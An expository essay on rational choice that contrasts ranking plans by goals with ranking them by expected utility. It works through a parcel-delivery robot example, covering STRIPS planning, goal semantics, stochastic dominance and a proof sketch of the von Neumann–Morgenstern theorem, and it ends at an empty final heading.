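# Rational agency as preference over plans: from utility to expected utility

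## Plans, outcomes and utility, with and without uncertainty

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and preferences. The agent can be a person, a firm or a machine, as long as it has options and ranks them. In the standard account, shared by philosophers, economists and computer scientists, a rational agent chooses by ranking plans. When it knows what each plan will lead to, it picks the plan with the result it likes best. When it does not know, it gives each possible result a number, called a utility, and picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the plan's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Rational Decisions*, a lecture by Lascarides for a University of Edinburgh course on reasoning and agents, defines an agent as rational if and only if it chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

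The account concerns how agents should choose. Economists also use it to predict how people do choose, and its predictions are often wrong. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, bad predictions do not determine how people ought to choose.

When an agent knows what each plan will lead to, it chooses the plan whose outcome has the highest utility, and the utilities only restate its ranking of outcomes. When results are uncertain, it chooses the plan with the highest average utility, weighted by probability, so the choice can also depend on how far apart the utilities are. A ranking doesn't determine those distances, so an agent can rank outcomes consistently and still have no utilities suitable for averaging.

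### Plans and outcomes

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a building. It can deliver the parcel early, deliver it late, or lose it, and it prefers these outcomes in that order.

A plan is a set of actions that the agent chooses as one object. In the simplest case it is a fixed sequence, such as leaving the mail room, turning left and going up the ramp. LaValle (2020), in *A plan*, also describes conditional plans. If the agent cannot predict what state it will be in, the plan can specify an action for each state, so that a robot takes the lift if it works and the ramp if it does not. If the agent cannot measure the state either, the actions have to depend on whatever information it has at that point. The agent still makes a single choice between whole plans, including all their branches.

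Decisions that the agent makes at the same time can also be combined into one plan. *One-Off Decisions*, a section of a textbook on artificial agents, describes a robot on its way to the mail. The robot has to choose between a short route, where it may slip and fall down the stairs, and a longer one. It also has to choose whether to wear pads, which soften a fall but add weight. The textbook treats the two choices as one composite decision with four possible values, one for each combination. The number of plans grows quickly (ten yes-or-no decisions already make 1,024), but a definition only requires plans that the agent could compare, so nobody has to list them all.

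An outcome includes everything the agent cares about in how things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility gives the example of someone who is planning an outing with friends and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" is an outcome, but "I have a bathing suit" is not, because its worth depends on whether the friends go to the beach or to the tennis courts. The three-outcome robot cares only about the parcel, so "early" fully describes an outcome for it. If it also cared about its battery, arriving early with a full battery and arriving early with an empty one would be two outcomes, and its ranking would have to cover both.

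### The rule for known results

A preference relation specifies whether the agent ranks one outcome at least as high as another. The agent strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B but does not rank B at least as high as A. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other.

Two conditions make such a relation a proper ranking. The completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The transitivity axiom requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Both can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The force of this objection depends on what a preference is.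 If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the agent will end up picking something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and an agent may lack such a judgment. Both conditions are easy to accept for the outcomes early, late and lost.

A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers and equal numbers where it is indifferent. The rule for known results is then:

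The agent prefers plan A to plan B exactly when u(result of A) > u(result of B).

*Utility Theory*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes for computer scientists, states the same rule using a function that maps each action to its single outcome. The agent finds the outcome it most prefers among those it can reach, then takes an action that leads to it. The notes add that an "action" may be a whole plan.

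If there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's ranking is complete and transitive, a suitable u exists and can be built by counting. For each outcome x, u(x) is the number of outcomes, including x itself, that the agent ranks no higher than x. A lost parcel gets 1, a late one 2, and an early one 3. If the agent ranks x at least as high as y, then by transitivity it ranks everything that is no higher than y no higher than x, so u(x) is at least as large as u(y). If the agent strictly prefers x to y, u(x) is larger, because x is included in the count for x but not in the count for y. If the agent is indifferent between them, u(x) and u(y) are each at least as large as the other, so they are equal. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases.

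It works in the other direction too. An agent that preferred early to late, late to lost, and lost to early would need u(early) > u(late) > u(lost) > u(early), and no numbers satisfy that. So for a finite set, having a utility function of this kind and having a complete, transitive ranking come to the same thing. (Infinite sets sometimes need extra conditions, since the counting may never finish.)

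The numbers 0, 5 and 10 would work just as well as 1, 2 and 3, and so would −40, 0.1 and a million. Let g be any strictly increasing function. Then g(u(x)) > g(u(y)) exactly when u(x) > u(y), so replacing u with g(u) doesn't change any choice between plans with known results. Utilities for which only the order matters are called ordinal utilities.

Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for comparison, is a familiar scale of the same type. One mineral gets a higher number than another if it can scratch the other and the other cannot scratch it. Talc has 1 and topaz has 8, but this does not mean that topaz is eight times as hard. Replacing each number n with 36 to the power n would lose no information, because the minerals would stay in the same order.

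It would be the same mistake to read 0, 5 and 10 as showing that a late parcel is halfway between a lost one and an early one. Kutztown University's *Rational Decisions*, another set of lecture slides, explains that an agent's choices among guaranteed prizes show only how it ranks them. Someone watching the robot choose between guaranteed results could therefore never learn whether to assign a late parcel 5 or 8. According to the same slides, an agent can be entirely rational without representing utilities at all, so the robot need not contain either number.

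### Uncertain results

The robot now has two plans. The safe plan takes the long route and is certain to deliver late. The fast plan takes the short route, delivering early with probability 0.6 and losing the parcel with probability 0.4.

The rule for known results does not apply here. *A Plan and Its Execution* (LaValle, 2020) explains that once nature can interfere, we must distinguish a plan from its execution, because an agent can run the same plan many times from the same starting point and end up in different states. So "the result of the fast plan" no longer refers to a single outcome. The fast plan instead has a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The safe plan also has a lottery, with one outcome at probability 1.

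Sometimes the ranking of outcomes is still enough. If the worst that could happen on the short way were a late delivery, the fast plan could never turn out worse than the safe one and might well turn out better, so the robot should take it whatever the utilities are. But the actual fast plan has a 0.6 chance of delivering the parcel early and a 0.4 chance of losing it. The robot ranks early above late and late above lost, but this ranking doesn't determine whether the chance of an early delivery makes up for the chance of a lost parcel.

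The agent could instead use a rule that needs only the ranking. The University of Toronto notes include maximin and maximax. Under maximin, the agent picks the plan with the most preferred worst outcome, so the robot goes the long way. Under maximax, it picks the plan with the most preferred best outcome, so the robot goes the short way. Neither rule uses the probabilities, which is a serious drawback here because under maximin the robot would still go the long way if the chance of losing the parcel were one in a million.

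Expected utility does use the probabilities. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability under the plan:

EU(plan) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of (probability of o under the plan) × u(o)

The probabilities can be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief, since the formula works with either. Decision theorists also disagree about what "under the plan" means when choosing a plan is evidence about facts the plan cannot influence. The robot's choice of route is not evidence about how slippery the stairs are, so the competing readings give the same answer here.

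Here is the calculation for two sets of utilities.

| Utility of early, late, lost | Fast plan | Safe plan | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 5 | Fast |
| 10, 8, 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 8 | Safe |

Both rows rank early first, late second and lost third. As ordinal utilities they describe the same robot, but the plan with the higher average is different in each. With early at 10 and lost at 0, the fast plan averages 6 whatever number a late parcel gets, so the choice depends on whether that number is above or below 6. The ranking requires only that the number be between 0 and 10.

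The University of Waterloo's *Evaluating a Decision Network* gives a classroom version of the problem that falls almost on this line. A robot's slow route has utility 6, while its quick route has utility 10 without a fall and 0 with a bad one. The chance of a fall on the quick route is an unknown q. Ignoring the pads the robot can also wear, the quick route has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − q), so the two routes tie when q is 0.4.

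The reason for the reversal is easier to see in terms of gaps. The fast plan has the higher average exactly when

0.6 × (u(early) − u(late)) > 0.4 × (u(late) − u(lost)).

With utilities 10, 5, 0 the two sides are 3 and 2, but with 10, 8, 0 they are 1.2 and 3.2, so the comparison reverses. An order-preserving change of u can widen one gap between utilities and narrow another to any extent. This doesn't affect how the agent compares single outcomes, but it can change how the agent compares averages, because that comparison depends only on the gaps weighted by probabilities.

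However, multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant never changes which plan has the higher average, because it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. For example, doubling every utility and adding 1 turns 10, 5 and 0 into 21, 11 and 1. The averages become 13 and 11, so the fast plan is still ahead. Utilities are called cardinal if they can be changed in this way, but in no other, without losing their meaning. The averaging rule needs cardinal utilities, which a ranking of outcomes does not provide.

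The same holds when every plan carries some risk. In the robot problem in *One-Off Decisions*, the chance of an accident is 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long way. With the textbook's utilities, the short way with pads has the highest average, 83, and the long way without pads averages 79.2. Raising the utility of an uneventful long trip without pads from 80 to 94 leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, since that outcome is still third best of the eight. But the long way without pads now averages 93.06, well above the other three plans.

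### What the ranking leaves open

The missing information can't simply be amounts of money, although a delivery company could presumably say what an early, a late and a lost parcel are each worth to it in money. Amounts of money are not amounts of utility, as Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A lottery ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for it makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper. The prizes and the chances are the same for both, so the prizes must be worth different amounts to them.

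Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. This definition does not obviously apply to robots, and even for people it assumes that there is one good they all ought to seek. Most decision theorists now take utility to measure preference itself, and they extend preferences from outcomes to lotteries over outcomes. Deriving numerical utilities from these preferences requires axioms beyond completeness and transitivity.

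*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility theory, distinguishes three components of the theory: utilities, probabilities, and the rule of averaging the utilities weighted by the probabilities. One could accept the utilities and probabilities but combine them differently, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst case.

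An old argument for averaging appeals to the long run. If the robot repeats the fast plan many times under the same conditions, then by the law of large numbers its average utility per trip will very probably be close to the expected utility of a single trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections. People choose a career or a spouse once or a few times, and it is unclear why facts about endless repetition should matter to such choices. The argument also assumes that the trials do not affect one another, but a failed course of antibiotics makes the next one more likely to fail. Finally, even over many trials, the average is only very likely, not certain, to be close to the expected utility.

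Another difficulty is that repeating the robot's trip many times does not make clear which plan is better. Over a thousand trips, the fast plan delivers roughly 600 parcels early and loses 400, while the safe plan delivers all 1,000 late. Repetition removes most of the uncertainty, but comparing these results still requires two facts that the ranking does not include: how bad a lost parcel is compared with a late one, and whether the values of separate deliveries simply add together.

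What further facts about the robot would make 5 rather than 8 the right number for a late parcel? And if there are such facts, why should a robot with only one parcel to deliver base its choice on the average?

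## The view that plans should be judged by goals and rankings

One way to deal with these questions is to avoid needing the number. AI planning researchers usually gave a program a goal, such as "the parcel is in the office", and had it search for a plan that would make the goal true. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reviewed the proceedings of the 1992, 1994 and 1996 AI Planning Systems conferences and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and made its criterion for success clear. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if it reached the goal, and all successful plans were treated as equally good.

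Goals are practical because they are short enough to write down, and a planner can use them to work out which facts and actions matter and when it can stop planning. A utility function alone has neither advantage. Haddawy and Hanks describe the extreme case, in which the planner can only ask which of two outcomes is better. It has to build two complete plans, work out every possible outcome of each, discard the worse plan and start again, with no guidance on how to improve the one it kept.

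Haddawy and Rendell (1990) add in *Planning and decision theory* that a planner who followed decision theory strictly could never stop planning, because any sequence of actions is a possible plan and an outcome includes all the consequences of an action, however distant. They quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who accepted that in the idealised theory a person makes only one decision, which is how to live.

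### Searching backwards from a goal

Fikes and Nilsson's STRIPS (1971) is the classic goal-based planner, and Haddawy and Rendell report that most planning systems up to 1990 used some variation of its way of representing actions. STRIPS keeps a list of facts that are true in the current situation. Each action has a precondition that must be true before the agent can act, a delete list of facts that may stop being true, and an add list of facts that become true. Facts on neither list stay the same. An earlier planner, by Cordell Green, needed a separate axiom for each thing an action doesn't change, such as an axiom stating that moving a block doesn't change its colour.

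The parcel robot might have these three actions:

| Action | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up parcel | Robot and parcel in mail room | Parcel in mail room | Robot holds parcel |
| Go to office | Robot in mail room | Robot in mail room | Robot in office |
| Put down parcel | Robot in office, robot holds parcel | Robot holds parcel | Parcel in office |

The search starts from the goal, "parcel in office". Only putting down the parcel has that fact on its add list, so that action becomes the last step and its preconditions become the new goals. The robot must be in the office, which "go to office" achieves, and it must hold the parcel, which "pick up parcel" achieves. The preconditions of these two actions are already true at the start, so the search ends. If the robot could also recharge its battery or open a window, STRIPS would never try those actions, because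 their add lists contain none of the goals.

STRIPS works on the parts of a goal one at a time, so it can put steps in the wrong order. If it puts "go to office" before "pick up parcel", the robot will leave the mail room without the parcel. STRIPS therefore simulates the plan, and if one step undoes what another needs, it backtracks and tries something else.

Haddawy and Rendell list nine limitations of the STRIPS representation. For example, it cannot represent events that the agent does not cause or actions that overlap in time. For judging plans, the most serious limitation is the last, the lack of any measure of plan quality. A plan either achieves the goal or doesn't, so a user cannot ask the planner to get to Tucson on as little fuel as possible. Planners often favoured plans with fewer actions, but that is only a rule of thumb, since one step across ice can be worse than three on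 dry ground. STRIPS also cannot rate a plan as fairly good, which a planner needs to do if it has to act before it has finished searching.

A goal of this type amounts to a utility function with two values, a high one, H, if the goal is true at the end and a low one, L, if it is not. Any two numbers will do as long as H is greater than L, and this remains so when results are uncertain:

EU(plan) = L + (probability of the goal under the plan) × (H − L)

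Since H − L is positive, the plan with the highest expected utility is always the plan most likely to achieve the goal. With two values there is only one gap between utilities, so the planner never has to weigh two gaps against each other, as it did in the parcel robot example. Haddawy and Hanks showed in 1990 that these two-valued functions are the only ones for which a higher probability of the goal always means a higher expected utility. A goal-based planner can therefore do without numbers for outcomes if the agent cares only about whether the goal is true at the end.

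### Goals as preferences, other things equal

Agents rarely care only about whether a goal is met. Wellman and Doyle's *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991) uses a stock AI example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse than many outcomes without bananas. If the monkey cared only about having bananas, we could not fault a plan that got it one bad banana after a day's work.

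Wellman and Doyle therefore start from a complete ranking of outcomes and define goals in terms of it. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) prove that the obvious definition, on which every outcome that meets a goal is at least as good as every outcome that misses it, fails when an agent has several goals. Suppose someone wants high pay and short hours. A well-paid job with long hours meets the pay goal, so it must be at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours. But the badly paid job meets the hours goal, so it must be at least as good as the well-paid one. The two jobs must then be equally good, so the person cannot prefer money to free time or the reverse. However many goals the agent has, the definition allows at most three grades of outcome: those that meet every goal, those that meet none, and those that meet only some, which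 are all tied.

Wellman and Doyle define goals by comparing outcomes only when other things are equal. They describe each outcome by a list of attributes, one of which is whether a certain proposition is true. The proposition is a goal if making it true, with all the other attributes fixed, never makes the outcome worse. A goal is strict if making it true sometimes makes the outcome better. Under this definition, high pay can be a goal for someone who would turn down a well-paid job with terrible hours, because the comparison is only between jobs with the same hours.

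What counts as a goal depends partly on the choice of attributes. In one of Wellman and Doyle's examples, a person likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. If "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" are separate attributes, wearing a raincoat is not a goal. But if the other attributes instead fix whether the person is wearing a raincoat when not in the rain, wearing one can vary only when it is raining, so it becomes a goal even though the person's preferences are the same. Wellman and Doyle suggest replacing such a goal with a more basic one, such as being dry, or restricting it to rainy situations.

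Their definition also shows which of a planner's usual operations are safe. If a proposition is a goal, then its conjunction with another proposition is also a goal under a suitable choice of attributes, and so is its disjunction. The reverse inferences are not safe. Someone may want a flight and a hotel room, but without the flight, a non-refundable room is worse than nothing, so the room is not a goal in its own right. Likewise, someone who wants a taxi or a bus ticket need not want both. Planners such as STRIPS routinely split a conjunction and pursue its parts. This does no harm when every step is certain to work, because the traveller ends up with both the flight and the room, but if steps can fail, the traveller may end up with only the room.

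A set of goals also ranks very few plans. Under Wellman and Doyle's account, goals alone rank plan A at least as high as plan B only if A achieves every goal that B achieves and everything else about the results is the same. If A delivers the parcel early but drains the battery, and B saves the battery but delivers late, the goals "early" and "charged" don't rank either plan above the other. Wellman and Doyle assume that the agent's own preferences are complete, so they attribute these gaps to the goals. They consider goals a useful approximation to those preferences but an inadequate basis for choice by themselves.

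### Ranking whole courses of action

A planner can express much more than a set of goals without using numbers. Son and Pontelli (2005), in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, consider a trip with three legs and ten ways of covering each leg, which gives 1,000 plans that all reach the destination. A traveller who gets car-sick prefers to walk but will take a taxi if there is no other way. Son and Pontelli therefore treat the goal as a hard constraint, which every plan must satisfy, and preferences as soft constraints, which a plan should satisfy if possible.

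Their language describes trajectories, which are full sequences of states and actions from start to finish. A basic desire can concern the final state, such as having coffee on arrival, or what happens along the way, such as never calling a taxi. It can use words like "always", "until" and "eventually". Each trajectory either satisfies a desire or does not.

The user then puts the desires in order of priority. To compare two trajectories, the planner finds the highest-priority desire that only one of them satisfies, and prefers that trajectory. Suppose a student can walk to school or take a taxi. The desire "time" is satisfied by using the fastest means available at each step, and "cost" by using the cheapest. The taxi is better if time has priority, and walking is better if cost does. The user can also combine the two desires so that one trajectory beats another only if it is better on both,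 in which case neither the taxi nor the walk beats the other.

These rankings cover matters that a goal about the final state cannot. But a strict order of priority allows no trade-offs. If cost comes first, the student should walk for ten hours to save the price of a ten-minute ride. The student could add a more important desire never to walk for more than an hour, but would then have to justify setting the limit at an hour and not fifty minutes. The language also ranks trajectories, and under uncertainty a single plan can lead to several trajectories.

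### Where to draw the goal line

The natural way to extend goals to uncertain results is to choose the plan that is most likely to achieve the goal. For the parcel robot, the choice between the fast plan and the safe one then depends on how someone words the goal:

| Goal | Probability under fast plan | Probability under safe plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0.6 | 1 | Safe |
| Delivered early | 0.6 | 0 | Fast |

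Both goals fit the robot's ranking, but they differ in whether a late parcel counts as a success. On a scale where early is 1 and lost is 0, a late parcel has utility 1 under the goal "delivered" and 0 under "delivered early". Whoever words the goal has therefore already assigned a late parcel a utility, and could only choose 0 or 1.

The extremes lead to strange choices when the probabilities change. With the goal "delivered", the robot would refuse the fast plan even if that plan delivered early 99 times in 100, because the safe plan never loses a parcel. With the goal "delivered early", the robot would take the fast plan even if that plan lost the parcel 99 times in 100, because the safe plan is never early. An agent that values a late parcel, but less than an early one, would reject both policies.

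A defender of goals could reply that the line is not arbitrary, because it marks what the agent finds good enough. Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which Wellman and Doyle discuss, treats goals this way, as aspiration levels. The theory explains why an agent might stop searching once it finds a good enough plan. It helps less when the only plan that could give an excellent result might also give a terrible one, because the agent still needs to know how much risk the excellent result is worth.

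Another option is to set a minimum probability. Haddawy and Rendell describe an agent committed to a goal to some degree α, which considers only plans with at least probability α of achieving it. Suppose the robot rules out plans whose chance of delivery is below α, then takes the remaining plan most likely to be early. It takes the fast plan if α is 0.6 or less and the safe plan if α is higher. Setting α therefore has the same effect on this choice as setting the utility of a late parcel, so the robot still needs a number in addition to its goal and ranking.

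It is also a cruder measure. Haddawy and Rendell object that the cutoff is arbitrary, because a plan that falls just short of it is rejected whatever its other merits. With α at 0.8, the robot would reject a plan that delivers early with probability 0.79 in favour of one that delivers late with probability 0.8, even though the late plan delivers only one more parcel in a hundred on average.

### Utilities built from goals

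Haddawy and Hanks accept that two values are too few, but they keep goals. In their model, each goal has its own utility function, which can give credit for partial or late success, and another function covers resources such as fuel. In the simplest version, the utility of a plan's outcome is the weighted sum of these utilities.

For a goal with distinct parts, the function can be a short list of scores. In their example, a planner must put block B on a red block. B on nothing gets 0, B on a block of another colour gets 0.7, and B on a red block gets 1. If a late parcel also got 0.7, the robot's safe plan would beat the fast plan by 0.7 to 0.6.

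Their longer example is a delivery of four tons of tomatoes, due in 240 minutes and worthless after 280. They divide the last 40 minutes into one-minute steps and give step i the weight (41 − i)/820. The weights fall steadily from 40/820 to 1/820 and add up to 1. A delivery of x tons contributes 10x times the weight of the step in which it arrives. Now take two plans that each deliver only two tons:

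| Plan | Probability | Deliveries | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 ton in step 1, 1 ton in step 2 | 39.5/41 |
| A | 0.5 | 2 tons in step 1 | 40/41 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 tons in step 2 | 39/41 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 tons in step 1 | 40/41 |

The first utility, for instance, is 10 × 40/820 + 10 × 39/820 = 790/820, or 39.5/41. Plan A has an expected utility of 39.75/41 and plan B has 39.4/41. A is slightly better, as expected, since the amounts are equal and A's deliveries tend to arrive sooner. A planner that maximised the probability of delivering all four tons would have no reason to prefer either plan, because neither has any chance of delivering them all.

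The numbers in this example come from questions about lotteries. Haddawy and Hanks imagine asking the decision maker what certain delivery would be as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing. The answer is two tons, which puts the utility of two tons halfway between those of zero and four. Someone else might rank the amounts the same way but accept a smaller certain delivery to avoid the risk, which would give them a different utility curve. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which the answers to many such questions fit a single utility function.

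The model also assumes that the agent's attitude to risks about one goal does not depend on how well it meets the other goals or how much fuel it uses. "Truck loaded" and "truck fuelled" violate this assumption if each is useless without the other, so Haddawy and Hanks treat them as parts of a single goal. They admit that whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the problem and the person.

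In return, the planner keeps much of the structure that made goals attractive. Williamson and Hanks's planner PYRRHUS, which assumes that actions have certain results, looks for the best plan, not just one that works. On 13 cargo-delivery problems, search rules written for ordinary goal planning generally sped up this harder task more than they sped up goal planning itself. The rules quickly led PYRRHUS to a plan that met the goal, and it could then discard any partial plan that could not beat that one. DRIPS, a planner by Haddawy and colleagues that does handle uncertainty, calculates upper and lower limits on the expected utility of a partly specified plan. In a version of the tomato problem with 41 possible plans, it evaluated only 12. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 plans, it eliminated 89 per cent. Haddawy and Hanks call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a few problems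 that the planners' own designers chose.

### When a ranking is enough

Some choices under uncertainty can be made from the ranking alone, without any further utilities. In the tomato problem, a closed truck can take a mountain road, which takes 60 minutes and two gallons of fuel, or a valley road, which takes 70 minutes and three gallons. The whole load arrives undamaged either way. So for every possible outcome of a plan with the valley road, the same plan with the mountain road has an equally likely outcome that is earlier and uses less fuel. Haddawy and Hanks can therefore rule out the valley road for the closed truck without knowing how much the driver cares about time or fuel. This and one similar comparison cut the 41 plans to 13.

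The general condition is stochastic dominance. One plan dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it has at least as high a probability of reaching that level or better. For the parcel robot, the expected utility of any plan can be rewritten as:

EU = u(lost) + P(delivered) × (u(late) − u(lost)) + P(early) × (u(early) − u(late))

Both gaps are positive under any utilities that fit the ranking, so if one plan has at least as high a chance of delivering the parcel as another, and at least as high a chance of delivering it early, its expected utility is at least as high whatever the sizes of the gaps. Suppose a third route delivers early with probability 0.7, delivers late with probability 0.2, and loses the parcel with probability 0.1. It dominates the fast plan because its chance of delivery is 0.9 against 0.6, and its chance of early delivery is 0.7 against 0.6. The robot should prefer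 it even though, on a particular day, it might lose a parcel that the fast plan would have delivered.

A planner with the goal "delivered" would maximise one of the two probabilities in the formula, and a planner with the goal "delivered early" would maximise the other. A ranking of outcomes therefore settles the choice between two plans when one is at least as likely as the other to meet the goal, whichever outcome in the ranking is set as the minimum for success. The ranking does not settle the choice between the robot's original plans, because the safe plan is more likely to deliver and the fast plan is more likely to deliver early.

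## The view that plans should be ranked by expected utility

To choose between the fast plan and the safe plan, the robot needs one more preference. Suppose it is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of an early delivery and a 0.2 chance of a lost parcel. If a lost parcel has utility 0 and an early one has utility 1, this suggests giving a late one utility 0.8. The safe plan then has an expected utility of 0.8, and the fast plan only 0.6.

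Frank Ramsey suggested measuring utility by preferences over lotteries in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If a tiny chance of Cardiff had been enough to make the lottery as good as Bangkok, Bangkok's utility would be barely above Amsterdam's.

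This would be circular as an argument for averaging, because putting Bangkok at 3/4 already assumes that the person values the lottery at its average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the circularity by starting with preferences between lotteries and assuming nothing about utility. They proved that if these preferences satisfy four axioms, there are numbers for the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Anyone who accepts the axioms as requirements of rationality therefore has to accept the ranking by expected utility.

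### The four axioms

The theorem applies to plans if we treat each plan as a lottery that gives each outcome o with probability P(o given plan). Two plans with the same lottery count as equally good, so if the robot cares about how it gets to the office, the outcomes have to include how it got there.

A lottery can have other lotteries as prizes. If L and M are lotteries and p is a probability, then pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. For example, if a coin toss decides between the fast plan and the safe plan, the overall chances are 0.3 for early, 0.5 for late and 0.2 for lost. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent cares only about these overall chances and not about the number of stages. An agent that enjoyed suspense would violate this assumption, unless the suspense were counted as part of the outcomes.

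In the table, L ≿ M means the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and L ~ M means it is indifferent between them. L ≻ M will mean it strictly prefers L.

| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all L and M, L ≿ M or M ≿ L | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N | The comparisons form a consistent order |
| Continuity | If L ≿ M ≿ N, then for some p from 0 to 1, pL + (1 − p)N ~ M | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery exactly matches the one in between |
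| Independence | For all N and all p above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged |

Completeness and transitivity are the same conditions as before, but they now cover lotteries too. This makes completeness more demanding. Besides ranking late between early and lost, the robot must compare late with every possible mixture of the two.

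Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose the robot would rather deliver late than accept any risk of losing the parcel, however small. It prefers early delivery to late delivery if early delivery is certain, but prefers late delivery if there is any chance of loss, so no mixture of early delivery and loss is exactly as good as late delivery. Son and Pontelli's strict order of priority among desires also violates continuity. Many people think they have such a priority and would refuse any gamble between death and winning $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a very small risk of death. This is good evidence that people's preferences are closer to continuous than they think, although it doesn't prove that an absolute priority would be irrational.

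The theorem relies mainly on independence. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the mail room is closed, in which case the robot stays where it is whichever plan it has chosen. If the robot prefers the safe plan when the mail room is certain to be open, independence requires it to prefer the safe plan here too, because both plans have the same outcome if the mail room is closed.

This reasoning depends on the robot getting only one prize from each lottery. It would fail for goods that the agent gets together, such as the flight and the hotel room from earlier. But the mail room is either open or closed, and what would have happened in one case can't improve or spoil what happens in the other. Critics reply that what might have happened can matter, and the economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate independence for roughly this reason.

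### From the axioms to the average

Assume there are finitely many outcomes, and let B be the best and W the worst. If the agent is indifferent between B and W, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and giving every outcome the same utility represents its preferences. So suppose it strictly prefers B to W. Write M(p) for the lottery that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. For the robot, M(0.8) is a 0.8 chance of early and a 0.2 chance of lost.

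We first use independence to show that a larger chance of B is always better, starting with M(0.8) and M(0.6). The robot prefers early to lost. Mixing each with the same 0.2 chance of lost gives M(0.8) and a certain loss, so by independence the robot prefers M(0.8) to a certain loss. A lottery with a 0.75 chance of M(0.8) and a 0.25 chance of a certain loss has an overall chance of early of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so it is the same as M(0.6). If we replace the certain loss in this lottery with M(0.8), the whole lottery becomes M(0.8). Since the robot prefers M(0.8) to a certain loss, independence implies that it also prefers M(0.8) to M(0.6). The same argument works for any p and q with p greater than q, using q/p in place of 0.75.

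Continuity guarantees that each outcome o has a probability p such that o ~ M(p). There is only one such p, because M(p) gets better as the chance of B rises. We define u(o) as this probability. So early has utility 1 and lost has utility 0. Late has utility 0.8, because the robot is indifferent between a late parcel and M(0.8).

The third route from earlier delivers late with probability 0.2. By independence, replacing the late delivery with M(0.8) makes the route neither better nor worse. The new route has a 0.7 chance of early delivery directly and a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of it through M(0.8), so the original route is exactly as good as M(0.86).

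In the same way, we can replace every outcome o of any plan with M(u(o)). The result is a lottery with only B and W as prizes, and its chance of B is the sum of P(o given plan) × u(o), which is the plan's expected utility. Each plan is therefore as good as its lottery, and by transitivity the agent prefers the plan whose lottery gives the larger chance of B, the best outcome.

| Plan | Early | Late | Lost | Equivalent chance of early |
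|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third route | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.86 |

The safe plan is more likely to deliver, but the third route is more likely to deliver early, so the ranking of outcomes alone cannot determine which plan is better. Given the robot's indifference at 0.8, the third route is better.

The theorem also holds in reverse, so any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected utilities are numbers. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture of two lotteries changes continuously with p, so it takes every value between the expected utilities of the two. Independence holds because the expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N is p × EU(L) + (1 − p) × EU(N). The N term is the same for pM + (1 − p)N, so the expected utilities of the two mixtures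 differ only in the terms p × EU(L) and p × EU(M).

The proof doesn't involve repeating a plan, so unlike the long-run argument, it applies to a robot with only one parcel to deliver. The average in the theorem is the total chance of the best outcome in a lottery that the robot considers exactly as good as a single trip.

### What the numbers mean

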